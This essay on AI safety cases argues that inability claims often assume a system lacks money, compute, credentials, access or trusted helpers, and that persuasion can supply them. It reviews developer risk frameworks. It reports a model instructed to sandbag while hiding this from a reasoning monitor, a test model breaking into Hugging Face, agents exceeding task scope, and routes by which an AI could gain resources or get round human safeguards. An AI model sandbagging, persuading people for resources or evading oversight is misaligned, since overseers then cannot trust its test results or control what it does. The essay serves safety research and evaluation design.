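# How persuasion can supply the resources that AI inability claims assume are missing

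## What an inability claim is and how it depends on resources

In AI safety, an inability claim is the claim that an AI system could not cause a given harm even if it, or its user, tried. Developers use such claims to justify releasing a model, for example by arguing that it cannot break into a power company's network or help a novice build a biological weapon. Many of these claims depend on the system lacking resources as well as skill. It has no bank account, no servers of its own, no passwords and nobody who trusts it enough to do it a favour. People have these resources, and a system that can persuade people to share them may be able to do what its developer thought impossible.

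### Safety cases

A developer can defend an inability claim as part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that fixed design rules did not lead companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

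A safety case has four components. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people must stay below one in ten million per year. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope specifies the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the system and with which safeguards. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics in older industries have said they give false assurance, although most practitioners consider them effective.

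For inability claims the scope deserves the closest reading, because any assumption about what the system does not have belongs there.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that could fill a safety case into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument holds that the robber cannot steal the diamond, perhaps because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. A control argument holds that restrictions, such as jail, prevent a theft the robber might manage if free. A trustworthiness argument holds that the robber does not steal, even with a clear opportunity. In a deference argument, the owner trusts the head of a security firm, who vouches that the diamond is safe. The AI counterpart of the security firm is an AI adviser, at least as credible as human decision-makers, that judges other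 systems to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these kinds of argument as systems grow more powerful, from inability to control, then trustworthiness, then deference. Inability comes first because it is the easiest argument to make. For that reason, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses an inability argument in its worked example on cyberattacks. It defines inability as the system being incapable of a harm "even absent any safeguards". Staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write that template, point out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who cites a capability test as proof of safety is implicitly making an inability argument.

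The general inability argument will stop working as AI systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated it weak for advanced systems, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still includes an inability branch in its worked safety case, but expects to remove it from any future version. Narrower inability claims will outlast the general one, however. AISI expects arguments from safeguards to keep relying on claims about what a system cannot do, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely, partly on the grounds that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment.

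### The standard argument, step by step

The argument begins with a red team, people whom the developer asks to think like an adversary. The red team lists strategies the system or its users could use to cause an unacceptable outcome if every restriction were gone, for instance after the developer had published the model for anyone to run. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the outcome is an AI system acquiring destructive power on its own, and the strategy is to survive and copy itself on the internet, at a profit, until it has a great deal of money.

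Trying out such a strategy would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are tests chosen so that a system that fails them should also fail at the harmful task. For the money-making strategy, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether the system can use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. For a terrorist's bioweapon project, they suggest a set of questions about the subject, with a pass mark of 50%. Goemans and colleagues propose using "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, to check whether the AI system raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

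The system must then fail the proxy tasks. One failure proves little, because the system might have succeeded with a better prompt, and an advanced system might underperform on purpose. The developer therefore trains the system further on examples of people completing the tasks, which is called fine-tuning, and shows that it still fails.

This adds the premise that fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the system has. Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. The system may be able to do the task in a way that the human examples don't show, the training may go wrong technically, or the examples may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile state may have better training data than the developer, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

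The developer also has to show that the system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns from its users or someone modifies it.

The last premise is that the red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with malicious users and with the AI system. No red team thinks of every strategy, and new scaffolding, meaning software around a model that lets it plan or use tools, has raised the abilities of existing models before. Clymer and colleagues address this with a margin of safety, in which the developer tests the system on easier versions of the dangerous task and shows that it fails even on versions much easier than the real one. AISI similarly advises reviewers to be less confident in an inability argument as test results approach the danger threshold.

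How much the argument proves depends heavily on the proxy tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxy tasks does not reliably predict performance in real decisions, especially where people and AI systems work together. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumption that it does, along with their other assumptions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested this assumption on a published case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer does not intend). The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for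 the more important claim that it lacks those abilities in actual use.

The Mechanical Turk example has a more specific gap. A system that cannot get through the sign-up form may still be able to ask a user to fill it in. The task measures what the system can do alone, but the money-making strategy allows it to get help. Clymer and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and a careful red team could add a task about recruiting help, but a team that tests one capability at a time can easily leave out such a task.

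### Unconditional and conditional claims

Clymer and colleagues ask developers to suppose that the system is running on unmonitored servers with substantial compute (processing power), and to show that it would still be unable to cause a catastrophe. They also do not assume that the system will stay short of money, since the strategies they list include making money online. This kind of claim is called an unconditional inability claim because it is meant to hold whatever resources the system could realistically obtain.

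*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also from 2026, includes an example claim that the system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Oddly, the evidence given for this claim is that the model was trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training affects what a system is willing to do, and someone free to modify the model could try to train the refusals away, so an unconditional claim needs evidence that the system lacks the ability.

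A conditional inability claim is weaker because it holds only as long as the system lacks some named resource. It usually takes the form "the system could not do this, because it has no money" (or no servers, or no password). To conclude that the system is safe, the developer also needs the premise that the system will not get the resource.

That premise concerns the system's surroundings, which makes the conditional claim resemble a control argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguish control from inability on this basis, since a control argument depends on measures in the environment. In a proper control argument, though, the developer has put a restriction in place and a red team has tried to get around it. A missing bank account often means only that the system had none on the day of the test, and nobody may be responsible for keeping it that way.

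*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that evaluators record what an actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and which human and physical constraints remain. A conditional inability claim assumes that one of the remaining constraints will last.

The closest published match to this distinction is in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. They define a system's "affordances" as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do with its present affordances. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with all the affordances it could eventually make available to itself. In their example, adding two six-digit numbers is outside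 a language model's contextual capabilities, but it is within the model's reachable capabilities if the model can browse the web to find a calculator.

In these terms, a conditional inability claim covers contextual capabilities, and an unconditional one must also cover reachable capabilities. Anyone with a browser can use the calculator for free. But many affordances that are more useful belong to people, and the system can get them only if those people agree or if it takes them without asking.

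Developers do not always make clear which sort of claim they are making. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's case covered the bare model or the model with tools and long-term memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without these details, a reader does not know which resources the claim assumes are missing.

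The same reviewers show how much a single resource can matter. DeepMind had assumed that a scheming system would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. The reviewers counter with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update did this damage without any stealth, because it went out through a privileged channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it. The outage was an accident, so it isn't evidence about scheming, but it does show that someone who already has the right access may need very little skill to do great damage.

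### The five resources

Five resources matter most for conditional claims: money, compute, credentials, access and trusted relationships. The claims in the table are invented examples.

| Resource | What it covers | A conditional inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds that the system can spend, or can direct others to spend | The system could not make a chemical weapon, because it cannot pay for materials or a laboratory. |
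| Compute | Processing power for running or training AI systems | The system could not run thousands of copies of itself, because it has only the servers its developer allots to it. |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys, licences and verified identities that let the holder pass a check | The system could not order dangerous biological material, because suppliers sell only to verified institutions. |
| Access | A working connection to a computer system, a facility or a piece of equipment | The system could not black out a city, because it has no connection to the grid's control network. |
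| Trusted relationships | People who will act on the system's word without checking it first | The system could not slip a harmful change into widely used software, because no maintainer would accept its code without review. |

Credentials and access are easy to confuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between permissions and affordances. To post on a social media site, a system needs both a connection to the site and authorisation to post there. The distinction is more troublesome when an employee runs a command on the system's behalf, because the system then gets the use of a connection without being given a password.

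An AI system may be able to use one resource to get another. Stix and colleagues note that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own privileges. A claim that a system can't do something because it lacks compute may therefore be wrong if the system has a credential that lets it get more.

An inability claim can also depend on the user lacking resources. Goemans and colleagues grade attackers from novices to well-resourced states, and Anthropic likewise describes the actors in its weapons scenarios partly by their resources. A claim that a model is harmless when used by an amateur with few resources depends on the amateur not gaining more.

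### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest, as in an accurate sales pitch, or dishonest. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, as when someone forges a message from the chief executive demanding an urgent payment.

Safety researchers worry mostly about manipulation. Stix and colleagues, for example, advise policymakers and other decision-makers to allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions. Elsewhere they write of systems that "persuade or compel" people to concede them. This broader wording suits inability claims better, because honest persuasion can also supply missing resources. Suppose an AI system raises funds for a project, says truthfully that it is an AI system and what the money is for,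 and receives donations into an account it controls. It has deceived no one, but any claim that depended on its having no money is now false. Similarly, if an engineer grants an AI agent administrator rights because the agent has correctly explained that the job requires them, any claim that depended on the agent lacking those rights becomes false.

Whether an AI gets resources through manipulation or an honest request still matters for blame and law, and it affects which remedies work. Training a system to be honest should reduce manipulation, but it does nothing to stop an honest request from succeeding. A developer who tests only for manipulation will miss the resources a system can get by asking honestly.

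Unconditional claims also have this problem to some extent, because they cover only the resources a system could realistically obtain. A developer may assume the system has unmonitored servers and plenty of compute, yet think it far-fetched that the system would ever have a million dollars or a senior employee's trust. The developer is then judging how persuasive the system is, whether or not anyone has tested this. Any inability claim, conditional or not, may therefore fail if persuasion can supply the missing resource.

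## Where current risk frameworks treat resources and persuasion separately

Large AI developers publish risk frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add once a model has such a capability. Most set separate thresholds for categories of danger, such as biology and cybersecurity. When a model stays below a threshold, the developer concludes that it cannot do severe harm of that kind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning across categories, treating the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm.

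That is an inability claim based on separate tests. Whether it holds for a persuasive model depends on what the developer assumes about resources and on whether anyone has tested the model's ability to persuade people to provide them.

### How the frameworks define resource acquisition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts capabilities into two lists. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI is still studying the capabilities in the Research Categories and has not set these thresholds for them.

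OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation, one of its Research Categories, as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". The restriction presumably avoids counting one danger twice, since cybersecurity already covers a model's ability to hack a bank to pay for its servers.

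It also leaves a gap when persuasion makes modest hacking skills sufficient. Suppose a model persuades an employee to describe a company's payment system, then uses modest hacking skills to break in. On a strict reading, neither category covers this case, because the model used a tracked capability, which the definition of autonomous replication excludes, and its hacking skills fall below the High threshold for cybersecurity.

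The definition would allow persuasion on its own, because persuasion is not a Tracked Category. A model that paid for its servers by asking people for money would have acquired resources in the sense the definition requires. OpenAI has not said how good at this a model must be before the company has to act.

The same document contains a counter-example. OpenAI defines another Research Category, long-range autonomy, as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or access, so here OpenAI does expect a model to get what it lacks from people, at least by manipulation. An honest request could give the model the same access but would not count as social engineering.

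In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts loss of control into three tiers, and the top tier includes a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". A model in this tier also outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

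Grouping the abilities this way suggests that models become able to acquire resources late, when they also gain superhuman skill. That may be true when somebody is trying to stop them. But a donor who likes a project gives money willingly, and a manager may willingly approve a reasonable request for a larger computing budget. A model in one of the lower tiers could therefore already have resources that OpenAI mentions only in the highest tier.

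### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to track persuasion as a risk category. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the first version's Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Because the threshold covered actions as well as opinions, it would have included a model that could persuade most people to hand over their savings or passwords.

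In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and that they do not fit the framework's criteria. The framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails.

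The argument is reasonable if persuasion is the harm itself, because a propaganda campaign works slowly and other people can answer it. The criteria fit less well when persuasion is a step towards some other harm, because the severity then depends on what the model does with the resources it gains.

OpenAI's Research Categories already cover capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. Persuasion would fit this description wherever a safeguard depends on a person, such as an engineer who approves access requests. Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reasoning and reported output from OpenAI's model o3 in favor of restoring persuasion as at least a research category.

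OpenAI said it would still handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. These measures mainly address mass political influence and would do little about an AI agent that convinces one system administrator to widen its permissions.

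### Testing for manipulation or monitoring it

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers part of persuasion again, under the category of harmful manipulation. Its other three risk categories are loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, names the same four risks. OpenAI describes manipulation in terms of influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. It has set no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory.

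OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other three categories, but prefers to deal with manipulation mainly after release. It argues that measures such as monitoring are better suited to many of these risks, including influence operations, than pre-release tests. This argument has some merit, because an influence operation usually needs many messages, which leave a pattern in the company's usage data, and a laboratory test cannot easily reproduce a real electorate.

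The reasoning is weaker for resources, because a single successful request may be enough to obtain them and can look like an ordinary work email. Monitoring also cannot show that a model lacks an ability, so a developer that relies on it is making a control argument and has no evidence for an inability claim.

A developer may also decide what to monitor based on what it thinks a model can't do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have caught this mistaken inability claim. A developer could make the same mistake with a model whose persuasive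 ability nobody has measured.

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before release. When the company added manipulation as a risk category in September 2025, a representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes the method. Researchers measure each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the participant to material without AI, a model explicitly told to steer people, or a model without that explicit instruction. Afterwards they measure the attitude again and give the participant a chance to act on it. This last step matters for inability claims because a model gains resources through persuasion only when people act.

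Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. The company lists manipulation only under misuse, where a person directs the model against other people. A model that persuades people for its own ends belongs under misalignment, where the relevant threshold concerns the model's awareness of its situation and its ability to get around basic oversight. Persuading a supervisor could be one way to get around oversight, but the definition does not mention it.

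Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers these an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement. The lower thresholds cover CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not manipulation. A model that could regularly persuade people to hand over a few thousand dollars might therefore reach no manipulation threshold, even though that sum could be all it needed to cause harm in another category.

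Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for highly manipulative models, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That may be true when a model manipulates public opinion, but a manipulated employee can hand over a password in seconds.

### The resources assumed

In both of its frameworks, OpenAI relies on missing resources when it discusses nuclear weapons, pointing to secret information, scarce fissile material, specialised equipment and legal controls. This is close to a conditional inability claim about the user, and one of the more secure ones. Persuasion cannot create enriched uranium, and a would-be bomb maker would have to get past many guards and officials. Still, OpenAI doesn't treat the matter as settled, because it says that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting.

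Google DeepMind sets its CBRN threshold by asking how much a model helps "low to medium resourced actors". But if the model can write appeals that bring in money or recruit a skilled partner, a poorly funded attacker may become better funded while using it. The attacker grades in Anthropic's *Risk Report* and in the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues have the same weakness.

The template's capture-the-flag exercises have a related limit, because they normally include no employee whom the player could ask for the password. They measure technical skill well, but they will understate the danger of a system that is better at persuasion than at hacking.

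One argument that OpenAI accepts for safeguards against a misaligned model is a plainer conditional claim that the model cannot cause harm because it lacks access to output channels or the means to persist. The supporting measures include limits on internet access, credentials and computing resources. OpenAI suggests testing these protections with red teams and with "canary" evaluations, in which the model tries to defeat weaker versions of the security controls. This makes the claim much stronger than one based on an accidental lack of access. However, the suggested tests target the technical protections, and a complete test would also include the people who can lift the restrictions.

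The frameworks sometimes grant a model extra resources. OpenAI tests whether a model can order precursor materials for a biological weapon over the internet. Under one part of its Critical threshold in biology, a model qualifies if, once somebody has connected it to laboratory equipment, it could make a dangerous agent "without human intervention". Read literally, that phrase excludes human help, so a model that persuaded a technician to do the one step it could not do itself would not meet this part of the threshold.

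| Document | Capability | Resources assumed | Treatment of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Autonomous replication | The model acquires its own, without using a tracked capability | Permitted by the definition, but with no threshold |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Long-range autonomy | The model obtains what its plan requires | Includes social engineering |
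| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Help with nuclear weapons | Fissile material and special equipment remain hard to get | A separate category with no tiers |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Loss of control, top tier | The model acquires them against active countermeasures | A separate category with no tiers |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Help with CBRN weapons | The attacker has low to medium resources | A separate threshold, for misuse only |
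| Goemans and colleagues' template | Help with cyberattacks | The attacker belongs to a set grade, from novice to state | The capture-the-flag tests measure technical skill |

### Claims given up and claims still made

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their own limitations. It said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and that it had no model at the Critical level.

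Neither claim still holds. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, which had more protections. OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology, partly as a precaution, because the model scored above the warning level on three of four tests.

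The company now relies on safeguards for these capabilities, such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on who may use the model. Several inability claims remain. OpenAI holds that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. It makes the same claims about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and also holds that both are below Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine its own alignment tests is also an inability claim.

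The biology claim rests on four tests of prediction and design. In one, Astra predicted how changes to a human protein affect its function, and scored 0.40 against a warning level of 0.60. In another, it ranked how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, and its best version scored 0.45 against a warning level of 0.75. OpenAI chose these tests because it considers design one of the main obstacles to creating a new pathogen. The results are decent evidence that Astra lacks the design skill, but they don't measure whether it could recruit a person who has it, and the system card's assessment of dangerous capabilities includes no test of persuasion.

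The self-improvement claim holds compute fixed more literally. In two of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a single H100, a specialised AI chip, and must train or improve a small language model. This is a fair way to compare research skill, but OpenAI cautions that success at this scale does not show that a model could run frontier-scale training. The tests also don't measure what a model that fails with one chip could do if it persuaded somebody to give it more.

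These results also assume that the model is trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperformed deliberately on the real tests, but it makes low scores less reassuring.

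A product can change a model's resources soon after its developer has assessed it. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can contact people by email, text message and Slack. It therefore starts with compute and access, and can ask people for more.

OpenAI tested extensively whether outsiders could manipulate these agents. In one experiment it sent them 16,600 hostile emails, some designed to make them reveal private information or divert payments, and recorded no successes. This shows that the agents are hard to manipulate, but a claim about missing resources needs a test of how often they can persuade people to give them something.

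On that side, OpenAI has a second model review certain actions, and it tested whether this model blocks unapproved messages, spending and expansions of access. The agents sometimes carried information from one job into another or otherwise exceeded the intended task. These moderate violations appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but an agent that keeps what it learns in one job may bring more to the next than its developer intended.

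### Combinations the frameworks do consider

Developers look for some dangers that arise from several abilities at once. OpenAI warns that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might bypass the company's technical safeguards, which could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Persuasion could also defeat a safeguard, by influencing the people who operate it, but it triggers no comparable requirement.

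OpenAI's cyber threat model for Astra goes further by considering attackers who combine individually harmless steps across several sessions, accounts and tools, and attackers who take over a trusted user's account. A trusted account is a resource that persuasion can supply. OpenAI also trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from the classifiers that screen its answers, so the two safeguards are less likely to fail together.

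Google DeepMind recognises that some abilities affect several risk categories. It treats skill at AI research as a risk factor for both misuse and misalignment, because a model that speeds up AI development could help someone reach other dangerous capabilities. It also says that risk assessment must cover abilities such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. Persuasion would fit naturally on that list, but it appears only as a separate risk category.

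Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. It could use this documentation to record how one risk category depends on another. When a claim depends on missing resources, the listed conditions should include the model or its user obtaining them.

OpenAI is also revising its older framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), it said it needed a broader approach than the current *Preparedness Framework* provides. It had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it improved its safeguards. The changes it described cover monitoring, alignment and computer security, but not a return to tracking persuasion.

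## How several true claims can fail as a set

A developer who assesses each danger separately may collect several inability claims that are all true and still be wrong to conclude that the system is safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has established four claims about an AI system:

- It cannot get a verified identity without a trusted helper, because a person who trusts it has to appear for the check.
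- It cannot get money without a verified identity, because banks and payment companies require one.
- It cannot get compute without both money and a verified identity, because cloud providers ask for both.
- It cannot do serious harm without compute.

All four claims are true in the example, though real banks and cloud providers are less strict. The system has no helper, identity, money or compute, so the developer concludes that it is safe.

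### Computing the reachable set

The reachable set contains all the resources a system could end up with by using each one it gains to obtain others. The computation starts with a list of the resources the system already has, R₀. The next set, R₁, adds every resource whose requirements are all in R₀, R₂ adds every resource whose requirements are all in R₁, and so on until a round adds nothing. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) defines this procedure for AI capabilities and calls the result the closure. The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one item. Serious harm can go on the list as a final item, although it is not a resource.

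If the system starts with nothing, the procedure stops at once. It needs a helper to get an identity, an identity to get money, both an identity and money to get compute, and compute to do serious harm. The system has no helper, and the four claims include no way to get one, so the developer's conclusion holds so far.

The result can depend on which resource the system starts with. If the developer gives it a verified identity, perhaps so that it can sign contracts for customers, the system has what it needs to get money, then compute, and then to do harm. Money alone would not get it compute, because the cloud provider also requires an identity and the system has no one to help it get one. Giving the system an identity is therefore more dangerous than giving it money, which is hard to see without working through the claims together.

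Suppose the system starts with no resources but can gain a trusted helper through conversation. To do this, it needs only someone to talk to, which most AI systems in use have.

| Round | What the system has | What it can now get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A trusted helper |
| 2 | A helper | A verified identity |
| 3 | A helper and an identity | Money |
| 4 | A helper, an identity and money | Compute |
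| 5 | All four resources | Serious harm, which the claims no longer rule out |

All four claims are still true, and an evaluator who retested each one the next day would find nothing wrong. The system used a helper to get an identity, the identity to get money, and both to get compute.

Harm requires compute, compute requires an identity, and an identity requires a helper, so together the four claims show only that the system cannot do serious harm without a trusted helper. The developer mistook this conditional inability claim for proof that the system is safe. That conclusion needs a fifth premise, that the system will not get a helper, and none of the four claims supports it.

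Not every new ability has this effect. Spera shows that after adding one new step, an evaluator only has to check whether its requirements lie in the current reachable set. If they don't, the set stays the same. For example, a system that starts with nothing gains nothing from the ability to blackmail someone with private emails it cannot read. Winning a helper by conversation has no requirements, so it always passes the check.

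Two resources can also be dangerous only in combination. Suppose the developer showed that the system could not earn or receive money even with an identity. A system that started with either an identity or money alone could not get compute, but one that started with both could. Spera proves the general point using two capabilities and a forbidden outcome that requires both. Two AI systems can therefore each pass a safety review and still be unsafe if they share what they have. Spera works at the AI company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, which is a reason for caution about the larger promises made for its use. But the proof is only a few lines long, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known the underlying fact.

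### What the failure proves

When the four claims fail as a set, the developer loses the argument that the system is safe, but the system may still be unable to do serious harm. Each claim concerns something the system needs for a particular step, and having it may not be enough to complete that step. A bank can turn down an applicant with valid papers. The helper may chat every evening but refuse to appear for an identity check. The money may pay for an hour of compute when the harmful project needs a year. Even a system with plenty of compute may lack the skill to do serious harm with it.

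The procedure leaves all this out and counts each resource as gained once the system has what the claims require for it. The reachable set is therefore an upper limit. The system cannot reach anything outside it, and may not be able to reach everything in it, because the set includes whatever the claims don't rule out.

It can be proved by contradiction that the system cannot get anything outside the set. If it did, there would be a first such thing. Everything the system had before then would be in the set and, since the claims are true, would include whatever the new thing required. But then the procedure would have added the new thing to the set, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if the evaluator has listed every way of getting each resource, including those that require nothing beforehand. An evaluator who leaves out persuasion can follow the procedure correctly and still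 get the wrong answer.

The failure of an inability argument matters even without proof of harm, because the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case. But someone who wants to show that the system is dangerous needs evidence about how often people agree to its requests for resources, how much they give, and whether that is enough.

Because the example is a single chain, the developer can also repair the argument by strengthening any one claim in it. If the system could not get a verified identity even with a willing helper, the procedure would stop after the helper. If it could not get money even with an identity, the procedure would stop after the identity. Where several routes lead to the same resource, the developer has to rule out every route or a later step that they all share.

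### Claims that depend on each other

Sometimes two claims each rely on the other. A developer might say that the system cannot get money because it has no verified identity, and that it cannot get a verified identity because the check costs money. Each claim is reasonable, but together they look like circular reasoning.

The answers rule out a system that has money but no identity, or an identity but no money. Logically, the system could still have neither, which is what the developer wants, or both.

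Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to prove that large programs work. Each part of a program may behave properly only if the other parts do, so engineers prove what each part guarantees under assumptions about its surroundings, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. They then want to combine the parts and drop the assumptions, since each part guarantees what another assumes. Abadi and Lamport pointed out in *Composing Specifications* (1993) that this reasoning is circular and does not always work.

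*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a small example that shows when claims that assume each other can hold together. Two processes each control one number, and both numbers start at 0. Each process repeatedly copies the other's number, and guarantees that its own number will always be 0, assuming the other number always is. Together, they keep both numbers at 0 forever. The first process to change its number would break its guarantee before its assumption had failed, and neither process does that.

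If "always 0" is changed to "eventually 1", each guarantee is still true on its assumption, since a process that copies a 1 will show a 1. But neither number ever becomes 1, because each process is waiting for the other. Abadi and Lamport explain the difference by whether a guarantee can fail at a particular instant. If it can, we can ask which guarantee failed first. A guarantee that something will eventually happen can't fail at a particular instant, because at any moment there may still be time to meet it.

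The claims about money and identity are of the favourable kind, because the system would gain either resource at a particular moment. If it starts with neither and needs each before it can get the other, it would have to get the first one without having the other. That is impossible, so the circular argument is sound. The reachable-set procedure gives the same result, because it never adds anything to the set.

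Claims that people will step in can often fail as a set even when each is true. Suppose a bank will eventually freeze a suspicious account if the cloud provider reports it, and the provider will eventually report it if the bank freezes it. Both claims can be true while neither company acts, because each is waiting for the other.

The proof for the favourable kind is by induction over time and goes back to Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy's work in 1981. Stark (1985), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, restates their rule in terms of the record of messages a process has exchanged. The guarantee must hold for the empty record, and it must hold for any longer record if the assumption has held for every shorter one. Abadi and Lamport express the same idea in terms of time. If the surroundings have behaved properly up to time n, the part must behave properly up to time n+1.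 Since nothing has gone wrong at the start, nothing goes wrong at any later step.

The extra step is needed because the system can get both resources at once. For example, somebody could give it the login to a verified payment account with money in it, which would provide an identity and money at the same moment. If the developer claimed only that the system never has one without the other, both claims would remain true, but the set would have failed. The proof needs the stronger claim that the system must already have each resource before it can get the other. Abadi and Lamport corrected their own work in a similar way. In 1993 they required only that the assumption imply the guarantee, but they later required the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption.

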